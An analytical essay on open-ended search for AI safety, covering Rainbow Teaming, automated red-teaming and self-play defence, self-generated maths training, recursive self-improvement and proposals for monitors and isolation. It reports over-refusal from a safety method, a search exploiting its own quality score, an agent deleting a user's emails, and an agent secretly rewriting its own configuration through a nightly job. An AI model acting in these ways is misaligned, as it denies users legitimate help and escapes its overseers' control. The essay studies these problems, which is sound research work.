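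In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing safety method called LLM-LAT on a Llama 3.1 model. The method almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless, risky-sounding requests that the model would answer fell from 92% to 0.4%, a drop that attack success alone doesn't measure.

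### What Meta did with it

Meta used Rainbow Teaming in developing its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, lists it among several techniques for generating extra adversarial examples for safety training, though most of the safety data came from people. Meta also collected borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, and trained the models to answer them helpfully. It measured false refusals separately from unsafe answers, a check that the repair experiment lacked.

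Samvelyan writes that Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve its Llama models from version 3.1 onwards. Meta's report gives no separate figure for the method's contribution, so Llama 3's safety results are not evidence that it worked. Meta's use of the method shows that a large developer found it practical, but Meta was not independent of the research, since Samvelyan and most of his co-authors were there.

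### Limits, remedies and later work

Samvelyan and his colleagues say the search is limited mainly by its fixed categories, the size of its grid and the computing power it needs. A run of 2,000 rounds took 14,000 batches of calls to language models and typically lasted about two days on a large cluster. The search is also poor at finding a prompt for one particular request, which they regard as a partial safeguard against misuse.

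In the last chapter of his thesis, Samvelyan proposes several remedies besides an archive that discovers its own categories. Each cell could store several prompts. Several mutators could work together, and their methods of rewriting could evolve. The judge could reason step by step before deciding, or a panel of judges could replace it. Where possible, the search could learn from outcomes in an outside environment instead of a judge's assessments.

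Other researchers have since taken up some of this. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell and drops the pairwise comparisons. These changes ease the limit on the archive's size and reduce computation, but Samvelyan also used the comparisons to stop the search from exploiting a numerical score. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) replaces the single mutator with several attackers, each trained to specialise in part of the archive.

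*T-MAP* (2026) applies the same kind of search to agents that use software tools. Its judge looks at the agent's whole sequence of actions and whether they achieved the harmful goal. This comes closer to Samvelyan's idea of learning from an environment, because the agent's actions have results that the judge can inspect, although the judge is still a language model.

Categories have changed less. *T-MAP* takes its risk categories and attack styles from earlier work, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also searches a structured space of risks and styles. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over attack strategies instead of exact wording and labels each cell by strategy. These labels make the results easier for a defender to sort, but the archive does not create its own categories.

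*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends correcting the success rate for the judge's known errors, which is simpler than using a panel. If people confirm only half of the answers that a judge flags, a reported success rate of 90% becomes 45%.

Liu and colleagues test repeated repair most directly. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender, and continuously improves at both through training. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the game penalises excessive refusal from the start.

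A theorem much like the one behind MAESTRO shows that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. This is because the defender can always refuse, which scores zero. If some prompt drew an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. "Safe" means scored as safe by the reward model, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's scores.

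Liu and colleagues' experiments help to explain the gap between 0.3% and 39%. When they trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, it quickly learned to resist almost all of them but did worse on unfamiliar tests. On one set of adversarial prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after training against an attacker that kept adapting. It still answered about 96% of harmless requests that sounded risky.

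The attacker also produced more varied attacks when the defender adapted, even without an archive. Against a fixed defender, 86% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This supports Samvelyan's case for letting challenges and solutions evolve together, but it makes his grid look less essential. A direct comparison with an archive-based attacker would show whether the grid still adds anything.

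Self-play didn't make the models secure. X-Teaming, an automated attack that runs over a whole conversation, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against three of the trained Qwen models, compared with 76% to 88% before training. One likely reason is that the attacker in training could send only one message per attack, so the defender was never trained on longer conversations.

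## Is open-ended AI itself a safety risk?

Samvelyan ends his thesis by arguing that if a language model can help find its own weaknesses and then train on what it finds, the same loop could extend its abilities in coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. The model would invent problems, solve some of them, learn from the solutions and move on to harder ones. He expects the earliest progress where an outside environment gives clear feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the longer term, he imagines agents that form hypotheses, run experiments and write research reports, including reports on AI.

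An open-ended search loop can repair a chatbot so that it resists more attacks, but the same method could create risk when it is used to extend a system's abilities, because the system becomes more powerful, perhaps in directions nobody chose.

He gives three reasons for thinking it could work. First, language models are good at producing variations on an existing example, which is what a mutator does. Second, they have learned from human writing what people find interesting, so they can steer a search away from results that are new but pointless. Third, the models will keep improving.

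Rainbow Teaming is decent evidence that models make good mutators. Samvelyan also predicts that they will keep improving, partly because of "more data", but he has just argued that human data is running out. If the loop is supposed to supply the extra data, he is assuming the improvement he needs to show. None of his three reasons explains how the system would determine whether its answers were right, and he doesn't discuss there what might go wrong with such a loop.

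### A test on maths problems

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, tested part of the claim on competition mathematics, with Samvelyan as a co-author. One model, the generator, rewrites an existing problem and supplies an intended answer. Another, the student, attempts the new problem 16 times. The solve rate $s$ is the share of attempts that match the intended answer, and it determines the problem's quality:

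$$\text{quality} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0.1 \le s \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program therefore keeps problems that the student gets right between 2 and 14 times, and ranks the harder ones higher. The student then trains on its own successful attempts. The lower limit removes problems that, like the sealed maze, have no solution. Most of the generated problems were of this kind.

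To measure diversity, a model labels each problem with up to three skills, such as algebra and polynomial factoring. The quality-diversity version of the search picks problems evenly across combinations of skills, rewrites them, and adds the hardest new problems to the pool it picks from. The simplest version picks at random from only the 7,500 human-made problems it started with.

The simplest version raised the student's score the most on unseen problems from the same collection, from 38% to 47%. The quality-diversity version reached only 44%, even though its training data covered about 3,000 combinations of skills instead of 2,000. The simplest version also did best on AIME, a harder and less familiar exam, where the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 96 attempts rose from 20% to 25%.

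This result is awkward for Samvelyan because building on earlier finds had helped in both MADRID and Rainbow Teaming. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the search was exploiting its own measure of quality. Suppose the generator writes a problem with a wrong intended answer, and the student gives the same wrong answer in 3 of its 16 attempts. The solve rate is 0.19, so the problem gets a quality of 0.81, and the three wrong solutions go into the training data. A sound problem that the student solves 12 times gets a quality of only 0.25. A search that builds on its highest-quality finds will then rewrite the faulty problem and probably produce more like it. Havrilla and colleagues checked the intended answers with a stronger model and found that those of harder problems were more likely to be wrong. The simplest version also yielded more usable problems from the same number of attempts,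 which may explain some of its lead.

Havrilla and colleagues then generated one large stock of problems in the simple way and used different rules to draw training sets of equal size from it. On the familiar test, the hardest mixture beat the easiest by more than 2.5 percentage points. On AIME, the student solved 25% of problems within 96 attempts after training on varied problems, compared with 19% after training on a random selection. This advantage became clear only when the student had at least 16 attempts per problem. Choosing for both difficulty and variety worked best at almost every training-set size. About 32,000 examples chosen this way produced a score of 45.5% on the familiar test, close to the 47% that had required 500,000 examples.

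Diversity made the student more robust, in that the student did better on unfamiliar problems. But the benefit came from sorting the results after the search, and the search that aimed for diversity as it ran did worse than random rewriting.

In these experiments, the generator was three times the size of the student, so some of the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge. When the student wrote its own problems, its score rose by 20% relative to its starting score, compared with 24% when the larger model wrote them. A much smaller model improved by 15% after training on problems it wrote itself. This is the most direct evidence for Samvelyan's claim that a model can extend its abilities by setting itself problems. It is far from endless learning, because each model went through only one round, started from human-written problems, and learned only from problems it could already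 sometimes solve.

### The wider circle

Some of the people around Samvelyan make bolder claims than he does. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, written by Rocktäschel, Dennis and others at Google DeepMind, argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Samvelyan is not an author, and in his thesis he says only that open-ended learning might lead to superhuman AI.

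Hughes and colleagues argue that a system able to outdo every human at a wide range of tasks must be able to discover things people don't know. A model trained on fixed data can't keep doing so, because an observer who had fully learned the patterns in the data would find nothing new in its output. They accept that a dataset sufficient for superhuman ability could exist, but doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance. What counts as new depends on what the system has already produced, and people seldom record in full how an idea developed. The system would therefore have to gather its own evidence, as scientists do when they propose and test ideas.

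The argument is fairly persuasive about what continual discovery requires. It is less convincing that open-endedness is "essential" to superhuman AI, because the paper's definition also requires that the observer can learn from the discoveries. A machine whose proofs no human could follow would not be open-ended from a human point of view, but it could still be superhuman. The paper's examples also show that existing systems are far from endless novelty. AdA, a DeepMind agent with 25 billion possible task variants to learn from, began to run out of new behaviour after about a month of training.

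The same requirement is central to Hughes and colleagues' discussion of safety. If people can't understand what a system produces, they can't supervise it, and it also stops being open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard human understanding and control as minimum specifications, and want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem". They consider control unsolved, since an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to correct and is "increasingly unpredictable by design". But this definition of open-endedness doesn't restrain a machine, because a system that people could no longer understand would stop fitting the definition but keep running.

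UCL DARK has worked on debate, a possible aid to supervision in which two language models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan, a co-author of MAESTRO, is among the researchers who have studied it. Samvelyan briefly mentions debate in his thesis as a way to evaluate AI-generated solutions more reliably.

Self-improvement has since become a commercial goal. Investors valued Rocktäschel's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, at four billion dollars within four months of its incorporation, according to reports cited by Pratty (2026) in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the company's first step was a free coding model for laptops, which its own AI helped to build. GV, an investor, lists "rainbow teaming" among the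 founding team's achievements on its page *Recursive Superintelligence*.

Roberta Raileanu, a co-author of *Rainbow Teaming*, leads Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness Team. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* that Kavukcuoglu, the company's AI chief, has credited recursive self-improvement with its latest advances. Recursive self-improvement covers any technique by which AI systems help improve their successors, so his remark isn't evidence for quality-diversity search in particular.

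*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. METR described the figure as very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns AI speeding up a company's research, which is different from a system choosing its own problems indefinitely.

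### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), who work on open-ended search themselves, examined its dangers in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Jeff Clune is now another co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence. Their central worry is that the designer of an open-ended search influences its products only indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who wants a search to invent intelligence has to guess which conditions will lead to it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy.

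Biological evolution shows how much the goals of evolved agents can differ from what evolution selects for. It favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced humans, who have desires of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, and who use birth control. A designer seeking beneficial intelligence could therefore fail in two ways. The search might reward something else, and the agents it produced might not want what it rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues add that this second mismatch isn't always bad, since much of what people value, including art and justice, depends on their not devoting themselves to reproduction. But the mismatch makes it hard to say what a safe open-ended search should aim for.

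The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and damaged the local ecology. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations. They suggest experiments, such as copying a search partway through and running the copies separately to see how far they diverge.

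One of their proposals uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind MADRID and Rainbow Teaming. The experimenter marks some cells of the archive as desirable and others as forbidden. The search must find good solutions for the desirable cells without ever discovering a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one. Success would show that a search can stay creative while avoiding known dangers, although someone would have to identify those dangers beforehand.

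Readers discussing *Alignment Newsletter #115*, which summarises the paper, considered whether open-endedness makes familiar safety problems harder without creating new kinds of problem. That seems right for many of the problems, because ordinary training can also reward the wrong thing or produce an agent with the wrong goal, as with the mouse in the cheese maze.

### When safety checks go out of date

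Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-endedness does create a distinct problem, because a system that keeps changing can't be declared safe once and for all. They build on Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty. Let $e(t, u)$ be the average error when an observer who stopped learning at time $t$ predicts what the system will produce at a later time $u$. Novelty means that for every such $u$ there is a still later time $v$ with

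$$e(t, v) > e(t, u)$$

If an observer of an open-ended system stops learning today, the system will always later produce something the observer finds harder to predict. An inspector who approves such a system in January may therefore know little about what it will do in June.

However, the inequality proves less than it may seem to. A real inspector can keep studying the system, and learnability, the other half of the definition, guarantees that further study will improve the inspector's predictions. Unpredictable behaviour also needn't be harmful, since a program could keep surprising people with chess openings forever. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of alignment (the match between a system's behaviour and human values) doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The mathematics supports inspecting the system repeatedly, but whether those inspections could keep up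 with it is an empirical question.

They cite agents built with OpenClaw, which can act on a user's computer and accounts. In one reported incident, an agent began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its record of the conversation and lost an instruction to ask first. This was a serious failure, but the agent was pursuing an ordinary task, so the incident is weak evidence about searching for novelty. In a more relevant case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any approval given before the job first ran would have been based on a configuration the agent no longer had.

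Sheth and colleagues also warn that individually safe components may behave badly together, and that people may be unable to reconstruct how a long search reached a dangerous result. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They illustrate this claim but don't prove it, and it may have exceptions. For example, a faster and more accurate safety monitor could improve speed and safety without reducing novelty.

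Their proposed safeguards mostly involve continuing supervision:

- Cheap monitors would check everything the system produces and pass suspicious cases to people or to more capable models.
- Limits on exploration would keep the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, or restrict how much more complex each product could be than the last.
- Isolated test environments would prevent the system from taking consequential actions while oversight was still immature.
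- Developers would repeat safety tests and update the system's alignment training as it changed.

Sheth and colleagues present these as directions for research, not complete solutions. A search limited to staying near familiar behaviour will miss some of the discoveries that make open-endedness attractive. They accept this loss more readily in medicine and robotics than in art or games, which seems sensible.

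### Using open-ended search as the test

One defence of open-ended search is that it is among the best ways to discover what a system might do wrong. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is a real benefit, and cite Samvelyan's work when they suggest using such searches to test other open-ended systems. But they argue that safety analysis is still needed, because the adaptability of open-ended systems can also produce failures outside the conditions anyone has tested.

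The details of Samvelyan's experiments strengthen their answer. Rainbow Teaming tests a model that stays fixed throughout a search lasting about two days, whereas a self-improving system might change before the search finished. After only one round of repair, the old prompts were already a poor guide to what a new search would find. This may not rule out testing such systems, since Self-RedTeam trained an attacker against a defender that was changing at the same time.

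The lack of a reliable judge is harder to overcome. In Rainbow Teaming, the judge has to recognise unsafe answers in categories that people chose and understand, and automatic judges make many mistakes even there. Nobody has a comparable judge for an unfamiliar scientific method, or for a change that an AI makes to its own training. A system that evaluates itself may overlook its own errors, and *SPARQ* shows how a search can build on such errors. Tests and proof checkers help in programming and mathematics, where Samvelyan expects early progress, but they only check whether an answer is correct, and a program that does everything it is supposed to do can still be dangerous to release.

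Testing by search also means provoking failures. That is acceptable when the failure is text in a laboratory, but an agent with access to real accounts could do damage during the test. The search is therefore safest and most informative when developers pause the loop, test a fixed copy in isolation, and use a judge that the system can't alter. Pausing would slow the improvement, and developers would still need a judge able to understand what the system had learned.
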